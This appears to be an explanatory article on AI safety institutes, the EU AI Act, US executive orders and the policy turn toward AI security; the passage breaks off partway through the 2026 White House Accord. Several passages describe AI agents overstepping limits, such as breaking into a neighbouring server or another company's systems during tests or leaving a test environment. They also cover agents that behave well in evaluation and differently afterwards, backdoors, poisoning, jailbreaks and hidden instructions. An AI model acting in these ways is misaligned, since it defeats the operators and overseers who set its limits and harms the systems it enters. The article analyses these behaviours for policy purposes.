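# The turn from AI regulation to AI security, and the role of national AI safety institutes

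## AI regulation by use, and the origin of the safety institutes

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test and study the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, usually without the power to regulate them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The European Union was then negotiating a different approach, its AI Act, which regulates AI systems mainly by what they are used for, such as hiring or policing. Since 2025, several governments have shifted their focus from use-based rules to protecting AI systems themselves and to the national-security risks that AI creates. The institutes have made the same shift, and the first two have been renamed.

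### Models, weights, safeguards and agents

An AI model is the part of an AI product that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, until the outputs are useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable computers without asking the developer, and can train it further to change how it behaves.

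A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. The UK government used roughly this definition in 2023, for models that perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the best of the day.

Developers fit such models with safeguards, which are measures to stop them from giving harmful help. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are filters that check what users send and what the model returns. The UK government conceded in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the safeguards of the time could not stop determined people, who might break them or exploit poorly protected weights.

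An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, so it can act over many steps. The European Commission, the EU's executive, notes that the AI Act has no separate category for agents and that its definitions of a model and a system already cover them. The Act's tiers apply to systems, and a model becomes part of a system once someone adds components such as a user interface.

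### The tiers of the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems into four tiers by the risk their use poses to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Some practices are illegal outright, including certain kinds of social scoring, predictive policing based only on profiling, and scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build face-recognition databases. Employers and schools also may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

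High-risk systems are legal but subject to the heaviest duties. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or if it matches a use case in Annex III of the Act. The annex lists specific uses within eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, so operating in one of those areas does not by itself make a system high-risk. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. It must also carry out a conformity assessment and register the system in an EU database before selling it, and keep the documentation for ten years. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign competent and trained staff to oversee it.

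Transparency duties are lighter. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labeled. Every other system counts as minimal risk and has no obligations under the tiers. When the Commission prepared its proposal, 85% of AI systems were estimated to fall into this group.

Suppose one company builds a language model into a tool that ranks job applications, and another builds the same model into a spelling checker. The EU AI Act classes the ranking tool as high-risk because, according to *Recital 57* in the law's explanatory preamble, such systems can affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers. The spelling checker matches nothing on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so its provider owes none of the high-risk duties. Worked examples from the European Commission show that the distinctions are fine even within recruitment.

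| Tool | Position under the Act | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter | High-risk | The scores shape who gets an interview |
| Sorts CVs into a searchable database | Exempt from the high-risk tier | It performs a narrow procedural task |
| Suggests changes to a candidate's own CV | Outside the listed use | The candidate runs it, beyond the employer's control |
| Flags discriminatory wording in a job advert | Outside the listed use | It does not select people |

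Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an AI tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a person makes the final choice (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*).

According to Lumenova AI (2026), a software vendor, an amending law of July 2026 set the high-risk duties to begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The prohibitions and transparency duties already apply.

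### What regulation by use takes for granted

Regulation by use works when regulators can predict from a tool's use what could go wrong. In recruitment, for example, employers discriminated long before they had software to help them, so the harm is already familiar, and a tester can check for it by comparing how a tool treats applications from men and from women. Regulators also need somebody to hold responsible. In recruitment, they can locate the employer and find the provider in the EU database, and a rejected applicant has someone to complain about.

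Regulation by use fits general-purpose models badly. Their developers train them before anyone has settled what they will be used for, and other firms and individual users decide that later. A model that can find errors in a company's own code can also help an intruder find openings in someone else's. A criminal who asks for that help will not file documentation or appoint a trained overseer, and no provider will declare network intrusion as an intended use and submit it for a conformity assessment. If the criminal has a copy of the model's weights, the developer cannot cut off access by closing an account.

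EU legislators saw part of this problem and added separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply whatever system the model is used in. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The model's provider must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

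The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and requires its provider to assess and reduce that risk. The amount of computing is a stand-in for ability, so a provider may rebut the presumption with evidence that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to theirs. Providers generally cannot rebut the presumption by pointing to safeguards because, in the Commission's reading, safeguards can make the risk acceptable but the model still presents it.

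However, rules on models do not replace rules on uses. Testing whether a model can attack a network does not show whether a ranking tool built on it marks down disabled applicants, and systems far from the frontier can also treat them unfairly. A government that replaces use-based rules with frontier model testing gives up protection that the tests cannot provide.

### Executive Order 14110

The United States had no federal law like the AI Act, but President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) reports that the order directed over 50 federal bodies to take more than 100 specific actions. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), combines both ways of governing AI. Its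 passages on civil rights and consumer protection concern uses such as hiring, housing and healthcare, and rely heavily on existing laws.

Section 4 of the order concerns the models. Its central term, "dual-use foundation model", means a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards do not change a model's classification, as under the EU's rules for the largest models.

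Companies developing these models had to report three kinds of information to the federal government:

- their training activities, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the weights, and the physical and digital measures that protected them;
- the results of red-teaming, meaning structured attempts to find a system's flaws, and what the company had done about them.

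Until the Commerce Department set more detailed criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster of that size, running at full theoretical speed, would take between eleven and twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

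The order based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a statute for securing the industrial supplies that national defence needs. Security reasoning, including concern about the theft of model weights, was therefore already part of American AI policy in 2023. The duty only required companies to report, and they did not need the government's permission to release a model. It ended when President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

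### The first institutes

The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023. Its original job was to accelerate the country's own capability in general-purpose models, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. By September it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its emphasis had changed. The first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), described its mission as building a research team inside government that could evaluate risks from frontier AI. The taskforce wanted a neutral third party to develop the tests because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". Its main examples of risk were cyberattacks and biology.

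On 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. By the UK government's count, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration and agreed that AI "poses significant risks". Participating countries also agreed to a scientific report on advanced AI, and the UK asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair its writing group. The report was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

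The institute opened on the second day of the summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented it as a permanent version of the taskforce. However, Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the institute would take over only the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capability would remain with the ministry.

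In its founding paper the UK government set the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. It was to evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. The first evaluations were to cover four areas:

- abilities that malicious people could exploit, in cybercrime, biology, chemistry or disinformation;
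- effects on society, including bias, discrimination, psychological harm and damage to democracy;
- the strength of safeguards and the security of the systems themselves;
- loss of control, for example through a model that deceives its operators or copies itself.

The paper placed both safety and security within the institute's scope, so security was already part of its work before it was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The original programme also went beyond national security, covering discrimination and effects on democracy as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

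Ministers argued that the state should do this work because most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, with no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. They also argued that tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have.

The institute had no regulatory power. It would not determine government regulation, declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies would share information with it voluntarily. Its role was limited partly for a technical reason. Evaluators can underestimate a system, because failing to draw out an ability does not prove that the ability is absent. The founding paper listed this among the problems the institute should research.

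The American institute had a narrower brief at first. In the week of Biden's order, the U.S. Department of Commerce placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards (*At the Direction of President Biden*, 2023). The institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide environments where researchers could test for emerging risks.

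In July 2024, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In the transcript, CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she said that existing regulators had authority over uses such as lending and employment decisions, while her institute dealt with the underlying frontier models. She called the institute "not a regulatory organization" and thought this helped it keep up with a fast-moving technology. The leading developers had committed to work with it on tests before release. Its draft guidance on preventing deliberate misuse, with seven objectives and 21 practices, was voluntary.

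Kelly expected industry to cooperate because accidents put customers off. That is plausible for harms that customers notice, but less so for a model that serves its paying users well and also helps a stranger attack somebody else, which is the kind of harm that Section 4 of the order singled out.

The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists Japan, Canada, France, South Korea, Singapore and the United States as countries that followed the British model and set up their own institutes, although the American institute was announced in the same week that the British one launched. In May 2024 NIST released the American institute's strategic vision and announced a plan to convene the world's institutes in the San Francisco area later that year.

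## What "AI security" means and how it differs from AI safety

In a February 2025 letter to the chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), explained why the AI Safety Institute was becoming the AI Security Institute. He wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were people using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

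In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, used the same phrase for something else. It wrote that Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed in June, appeared to shift from AI safety to AI security, which it described as "protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks". Kyle had meant protecting the public from criminals who use AI. Measures against one danger do little about the other. Securing a model's weights does not stop a paying customer from asking it for help with fraud, and training it to refuse such requests does not keep a thief off the developer's servers.

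Both usages are also narrower than the policies behind them. According to the Congressional Research Service's own summary, Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to harden government networks against AI-enabled attacks, which is a separate task from protecting AI. Kyle closed his letter with a warning, taken from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, that risks might also come "from the models themselves". Together, the two documents cover four different tasks.

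### Four tasks under one name

Suppose a company trains a model and sells access to it as a coding agent, which writes and runs programs for customers. The four tasks then look like this:

- Protection means keeping attackers from copying, altering, manipulating or disabling an AI system. The company protects its agent when it stops an intruder from copying the weights.
- Misuse prevention means keeping people from getting harmful help from an AI system. The company prevents misuse when its safeguards stop a customer from using the agent to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.
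- Defence against AI-enabled attacks means making other systems withstand attacks that somebody carries out with AI. A hospital does this when it repairs a flaw in its network before a criminal finds the flaw with an AI tool.
- Containment means limiting what an AI system can do when it departs from its instructions. The company needs containment if a customer asks the agent to fix a faulty program and the agent breaks into a neighbouring server to finish the job.

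Protection and containment together make up the security of AI systems. Misuse prevention and defence against AI-enabled attacks deal with harm to other people and organisations. Governments treat that harm as a national-security risk when it is grave enough.

The work also falls to different people. The company can protect, contain and put safeguards on its own model, but the hospital has to repair its own network. Although the hospital doesn't control any of the models, its repairs help against attacks that use any of them, including a stolen copy whose new owner has trained the safeguards away.

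Official guidance often covers only some of these tasks. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines for organisations that are adopting AI. Its three focus areas are securing AI systems, thwarting AI-enabled attacks, and using AI for cyber defence. The first two match protection and defence in the list above, while the third is a means that could serve either. Misuse prevention and containment have no area of their own. It makes sense to leave out misuse for this audience, since a firm that buys an AI product has little influence over what strangers ask the underlying model. But the lack of a containment area is harder to justify now that ordinary firms run agents. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, now replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, but lists the same three areas.

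Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define the field more broadly in *AI Security Priorities*. They interviewed more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, and held a workshop to rank priorities. Participants rated a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important. Rules on what agents may do in outside systems came third, and research on AI that writes more secure code came fifth. The paper also recommends common terminology, which the field lacks. Gekker and two of his co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and they disclose that the recommendations could enlarge its market.

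### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security has three classic aims, often called the triad. Confidentiality means that only the right people can see sensitive information, integrity means that nobody has corrupted the data or the system, and availability means that the system works when people need it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) sets out what each aim means for AI.

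Confidentiality covers a model's weights and training data, the developer's proprietary algorithms, and users' prompts and the model's responses. Secrets can leak without any attack. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Samsung engineers pasted the company's semiconductor source code into a public chatbot in April 2023 to have it checked, and Samsung then banned the tool.

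Stealing a model's weights differs from most theft because the owner keeps a working original. Some official wording does not cover this case. SecurityWeek reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rehearsed the response to AI incidents with more than 50 experts. CISA's description of an incident began with the triad but then required "disruption to the system's behavior". Read literally, that would exclude the quiet copying of weights.

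Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the weights, the training data or the computers that train and run the model. A reviewer can check conventional software for a line of code that should not be there, but nobody can check a model's weights in the same way, because its behaviour comes from training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted by an attacker, acts normally until its trigger appears. Developers therefore test behaviour, record where data came from, and sign the finished files cryptographically. A signature proves only that a file has not changed since it was signed, so it offers no protection if the training data was already bad.

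Banerjee and Aarne are somewhat more hopeful about inspection. The defences they list include searching the weights for malicious patterns, though they consider all of them underdeveloped. They also distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is easier to catch because it shows up in ordinary performance tests. They consider integrity the neglected part of the triad, because companies already have a financial reason to prevent outages and protect availability, and the research organisation RAND has already produced a detailed framework for defending against theft of weights.

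Availability means that users get timely and reliable access to the model. An attacker can flood the service with requests, or run up the operator's computing bill until the service becomes too expensive to keep open. An overloaded service may also switch to a smaller model without notice, so users get worse answers but may not realise that anything has failed.

Misuse does not fit the triad well. A jailbreak, in which a user gets a chatbot to ignore its safeguards, leaves the weights unchanged and the service running, and may reveal none of the developer's secrets. NIST therefore lists misuse as a separate class of attack on generative AI. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to language models, rejects the extra class and classifies jailbreaks under integrity. It acknowledges that a jailbreak may leave the model's files untouched, but counts the change in the model's responses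 as a violation.

This solution stretches the meaning of "integrity". If integrity means that a model responds as its developer intended, every factual mistake is an integrity failure, even if nobody interfered. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) accepts that consequence and applies the triad to both safety and security problems, classing incorrect and unreliable answers under integrity. NIST (2025) kept to the narrower meaning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which excludes ordinary inaccuracy and defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system perform badly in a way that suits the adversary.

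Another option is to add aims to the triad. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds five, including safety, fairness and "agency control". Agency control means that a model cannot go beyond what its user wants, what its tools permit or what the organisation's policy allows. This is close to containment, which the triad does not include. With so many aims, however, "security" covers nearly everything that can go wrong with AI.

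### Whether intent separates safety from security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as a system's resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A security problem therefore requires an adversary, as well as something worth attacking and a weakness to exploit.

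A message that changes on its way from sender to recipient illustrates the difference between safety and security. Noise on the line and a deliberate attacker can do the same damage, but they require different defences. A checksum is enough to detect changes caused by noise. The sender computes a short number from the message and attaches it, and the recipient repeats the computation to see whether the numbers match. This doesn't work against an attacker, who can change the message and compute a new checksum, so the sender needs to attach a code that depends on a secret key instead.

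The same holds for AI. Testing a chatbot on a thousand randomly chosen questions gives a fair idea of how often it makes mistakes, but little idea of how well its safeguards will hold up against a user who keeps rephrasing a request until it gets through.

Other sources divide the field differently. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which Lin and colleagues quote, includes malicious use under safety and limits security to resilience against "technical interference". By that definition, most of what Kyle called AI security is AI safety. Lecture slides from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2025) define safety as concerning harm that an AI system does to the world, and security as concerning harm that outsiders do to the system.

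The two criteria give different answers when a criminal downloads a model that has no safeguards and asks it for help. The criminal intends harm, which suggests a security problem, but the system is not harmed, which suggests a safety problem. Lin and colleagues place misuse where the two fields overlap, but their formal definition of security covers only attacks on the system, and this criminal attacks a different victim.

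Rules for AI agents can be hard to classify as safety or security. If a bank forbids its agent to transfer more than $500 without a person's approval, the rule limits the damage whether the agent misreads a request or a fraudster tricks it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) concludes that the same constraint can count as safety or security, depending on which risk someone has in mind. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adopts the definitions of Lin and colleagues but sorts defences by the techniques they share. It groups safety with robustness, because both rely on enforcing constraints, and security with privacy, because both rely on access rules, encryption and monitoring.

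Agents that depart from their instructions are the hardest case for the intent criterion, because no attacker is involved. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that security policy has never depended on malice. US government policy on insider risk covers anyone with authorised access whose actions can damage national security, "wittingly or unwittingly", including an official who loses a laptop.

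Pistillo and colleagues want the government to apply the same reasoning to AI models, which now run on classified military networks. A model whose training left it with the wrong goals could leak information or commit sabotage without help from an outsider. Most existing insider policies, however, define an insider as a person. The evidence for such behaviour comes largely from controlled experiments, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may not behave the same way in real use.

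*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also describes an "agentic insider threat" and claims that no test before deployment can detect it. That claim is true only because the survey defines the threat as an agent that behaves correctly during evaluation and differently afterwards. It is not known how many badly trained agents would pass such tests.

Intent is therefore a useful clue but does not reliably separate security problems from safety problems. A defender needs to know whether the source of the trouble adapts to the defence, as a thief does and noise on a line does not. An agent that tries another route each time a barrier stops it also adapts, so its operator needs defences designed for an opponent, whether or not anyone would call the agent's behaviour intentional.

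### Six hard cases

The boundaries of "safety" are also unclear. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from safety science, the engineering tradition behind standards for cars and industrial equipment, which considers a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They find that in discussions of AI the word has spread to systemic injustice and human extinction, and also to milder harms such as those to mental wellbeing. They take no position on whether the change is good overall.

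The verdicts below use "AI safety" in the broad sense of preventing harm from AI, whether the cause is an accident, misuse or the system's own behaviour. A security failure is a breach of the limits on who may read, change or direct an AI system, or on what the system may access. Such a breach counts as a security failure even if no human adversary is involved.

| Case | Failure of | Adversary | Deciding fact |
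|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Security | The thief, possibly an employee | Someone has a copy without permission, but the model has not yet harmed anyone |
| Jailbroken chatbot | Both | The user | The user overrides the developer's limits and gets harmful help |
| Agent redirected by a hidden instruction | Both | Whoever wrote the instruction | A stranger directs the agent against its own user |
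| Poisoned training set | Security, and safety once the model does harm | Whoever planted the data | Someone has changed the model's behaviour without permission |
| Agent that leaves its test environment unprompted | Both | No person | The agent crosses a boundary that its operator set |
| Secure and accurate hiring tool that discriminates | Safety | None | Nobody breaks a limit, and applicants still suffer harm |

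The redirected agent and the agent that leaves its test environment can look identical at first, because the operator may see only that the agent is active on a server where it shouldn't be. The National Law Review reports that October 2026 guidance from three US agencies, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency, distinguishes the two. The guidance uses the term "control incident" only for uninstructed actions, and treats actions that result from a hidden instruction or a planted backdoor as instructed. The operator has to cut off the agent's access in either case, but the next steps differ. After a hidden instruction, the operator needs to find its source and better screen what the agent reads, while after an unprompted exit, the operator needs to set tighter limits and examine how the developer trained the model.

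Poisoned training data is a security failure if somebody planted it, but only a safety failure if the same false material entered by accident, along with millions of other web pages. The model may learn the same bad behaviour in both cases, and the developer may never find out whether the material was planted.

A hiring tool can be accurate and still discriminate. If a company's managers have long preferred men, a tool that correctly predicts whom they would hire will also favor men. Lin and colleagues count a similar case, a medical system that keeps its data secure but has built-in biases, as a safety failure. Discrimination would not count as a safety failure in the older engineering sense that Fearnley and Habli describe, because it does not in itself damage health, property or the environment.

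The choice of definition affects whether bias is covered. Kyle told the committee that the renamed institute would not focus on bias, and pointed to other work in his department, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. A few days later, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reported concern that a narrow view of safety could leave out bias in AI decisions. Neither the tests of frontier models nor any of the four security tasks would reveal the hiring tool's fault.

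## How far government policy has turned toward security

The claim that policymakers have turned from regulation to security implies both that they have repealed AI rules and that they are doing more about security. A government can do either without the other. The United States repealed AI rules in January 2025 without making anything more secure, and a month later the United Kingdom did more about security while keeping its existing rules.

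### The British renaming

Kyle announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would work with defence scientists and build on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

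The announcement promised a "revitalised" institute, but Kyle also said in it that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he said in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". The founding paper of 2023 only partly supports that claim, because it had included bias in the first evaluations. The institute's remit still included weapons, cyberattacks and the possibility that models themselves become dangerous.

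British regulation did not change. The institute had never had regulatory power, and Britain had no general AI statute to repeal. An employer who discriminates with the help of software is still liable under equality law. But a government team with access to the most capable models stopped treating bias as part of its job, and that was a loss. The department's other work on fairness supports tools and good practice across the economy and does not replace testing frontier models for bias.

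### American deregulation in 2025

The United States did repeal AI rules. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 and three days later signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) describes the new order as an instruction to end all the measures the Biden administration had adopted to regulate advanced models.

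The repeal moved policy away from regulation but hardly toward security. It ended the requirement that developers report to the government on how they protected their models, along with the order's provisions on civil rights.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name mentions neither safety nor security, and Lutnick complained in his announcement that regulation had been imposed for too long under the guise of national security. Yet most of the work he assigned to the center concerned security. He told it to test models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors in foreign models. He also told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

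The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also combined deregulation with security measures. It called for the country to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" (quoted by Klare) and told NIST to remove misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. It also proposed government testing of frontier models for national-security risks, highly secure data centres for military and intelligence work, better preparation for AI incidents, and a centre for critical-infrastructure operators to share information about AI-related threats. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), expects Congress to ask CISA about its efforts to set up such a centre, which suggests that the centre was still unfinished sixteen months later.

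### Executive Order 14409

The best evidence of an American turn toward security is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Section | What it provides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) to 2(c) | Agencies strengthen the cyber defence of military, intelligence and civilian federal systems, and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools | 30 days |
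| 2(d) | The Treasury leads the creation of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | 30 days |
| 2(e) and 2(f) | Agencies look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities, and widen the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 30 and 60 days |
| 3(a) | Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | 60 days |
| 3(b) | Agencies and developers design a voluntary scheme for early government access to covered models | 60 days |
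| 3(c) | Nobody may read section 3 as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance of models | None |
| 4 | The attorney general gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None |

If many organisations scan the same software with AI tools, they will find many of the same flaws, report some that are not real, and overwhelm the people who write the repairs. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent this by coordinating the scanning, checking the reported flaws and deciding which repairs should go out first. Companies take part voluntarily.

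A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government early access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together. The general public may have to wait longer than these partners. A bank or power company among the partners could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems before attackers have a model as good.

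An earlier draft asked for 90 days, as Defense One reported in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump rejected that draft because he thought it would hold back innovation, according to the Brennan Center's critical analysis, *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the final order an important step. The order places no duty on them, which helps explain their approval.

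Biden's order required companies to report on their models, whereas Trump's invites them to hand over their models for testing. The government can learn more from testing a model than from reading its developer's report, but it can test the model only if the developer agrees. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The Brennan Center adds that a developer could apparently release its model even if the testers still had objections.

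Most of the order concerns defence against AI-enabled attacks. Section 4 relies on prosecution after the event to deal with misuse. The opening policy statement mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft, but no later clause directs developers to protect their model weights, and none deals with AI agents that exceed their instructions.

The order also shifted responsibility within the government. NIST, which houses the American institute, is only consulted on the classified benchmark, while the NSA decides which models are covered. CISA has to direct the defence of civilian systems after losing a third of its staff, and the White House had proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget, according to the Brennan Center. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. The order set short deadlines but relied on existing appropriations.

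### The memorandum on military and intelligence use

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which governs AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It replaced a Biden memorandum of October 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

The memorandum contains the protective measures that the executive order lacks. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that agencies must help guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries. The Congressional Research Service notes that this help can include sharing intelligence with the companies, testing systems jointly and providing technical support.

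Commentators disagree about the memorandum's direction. Klare sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the two June documents, citing the memorandum's demand for rigorous testing of the AI systems that the agencies use. By contrast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum supports constitutional rights only in words. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) concludes that American policy still favors innovation and light regulation.

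As Klare notes, the agencies must now test what they adopt, but a careful buyer would do the same, and the requirement does not regulate anyone else. The memorandum's ban on surveillance also adds little, because it covers only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, most of which was already prohibited.

In an earlier dispute, the administration opposed a company's limits on the use of its AI. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Defense Department responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge later found the designation unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center. The memorandum lets agencies end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy.

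### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The federal government's preference for voluntary measures lasted less than two weeks. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Mythos 5 can identify security flaws in software, and Fable 5 is its publicly accessible version. The classified tests that Trump had ordered ten days earlier did not yet exist, and the apparent reason for the directive, according to the Brennan Center, was a tip from another company that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding such flaws.

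The directive was meant to protect security, but it restricted use more bluntly than any tier of the EU AI Act except the outright prohibitions. It restricted access based on the model's abilities and the user's nationality, regardless of what anyone was doing with the model. Under its terms, a German engineer checking a hospital's network lost access just as a hostile intelligence service did, while an American criminal kept it. Use-based regulation would have based restrictions on what the model was for and whom it might harm.

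The suspension also shows the limits of section 3(c), which says that nothing "in this section" authorises a compulsory licensing scheme. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and export control is itself a licensing system, in which the government can forbid a transfer it has not permitted. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, omits the words "in this section", which makes the promise look broader there than in the order.

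Providers covered by the EU's high-risk rules can read their duties years in advance, but Anthropic had no comparable public standard to follow. The Brennan Center describes the government's concerns as vaguely specified. Some people suspected that the company's dispute with the Defense Department had played a part, which allies of the administration denied. Without published criteria, outsiders have little basis for judging whether it did.

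The directive may also affect the voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply. A developer might submit its next model early to avoid a sudden suspension, but it might also fear that the tests will give the government grounds for one.

### From voluntary tests to the White House Accord

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the administration finished its testing framework by the deadline at the start of August 2026. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that a White House official did not immediately explain which measures the tests would use or how the government would report the results. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their own models had broken into other companies'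 systems during tests. The framework addresses only part of that problem, because a test of hacking ability shows whether a model can break into a network, but not whether it will do so without being told to.

The next agreement did address uninstructed behaviour. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

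- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they enter technical systems in unintended ways;
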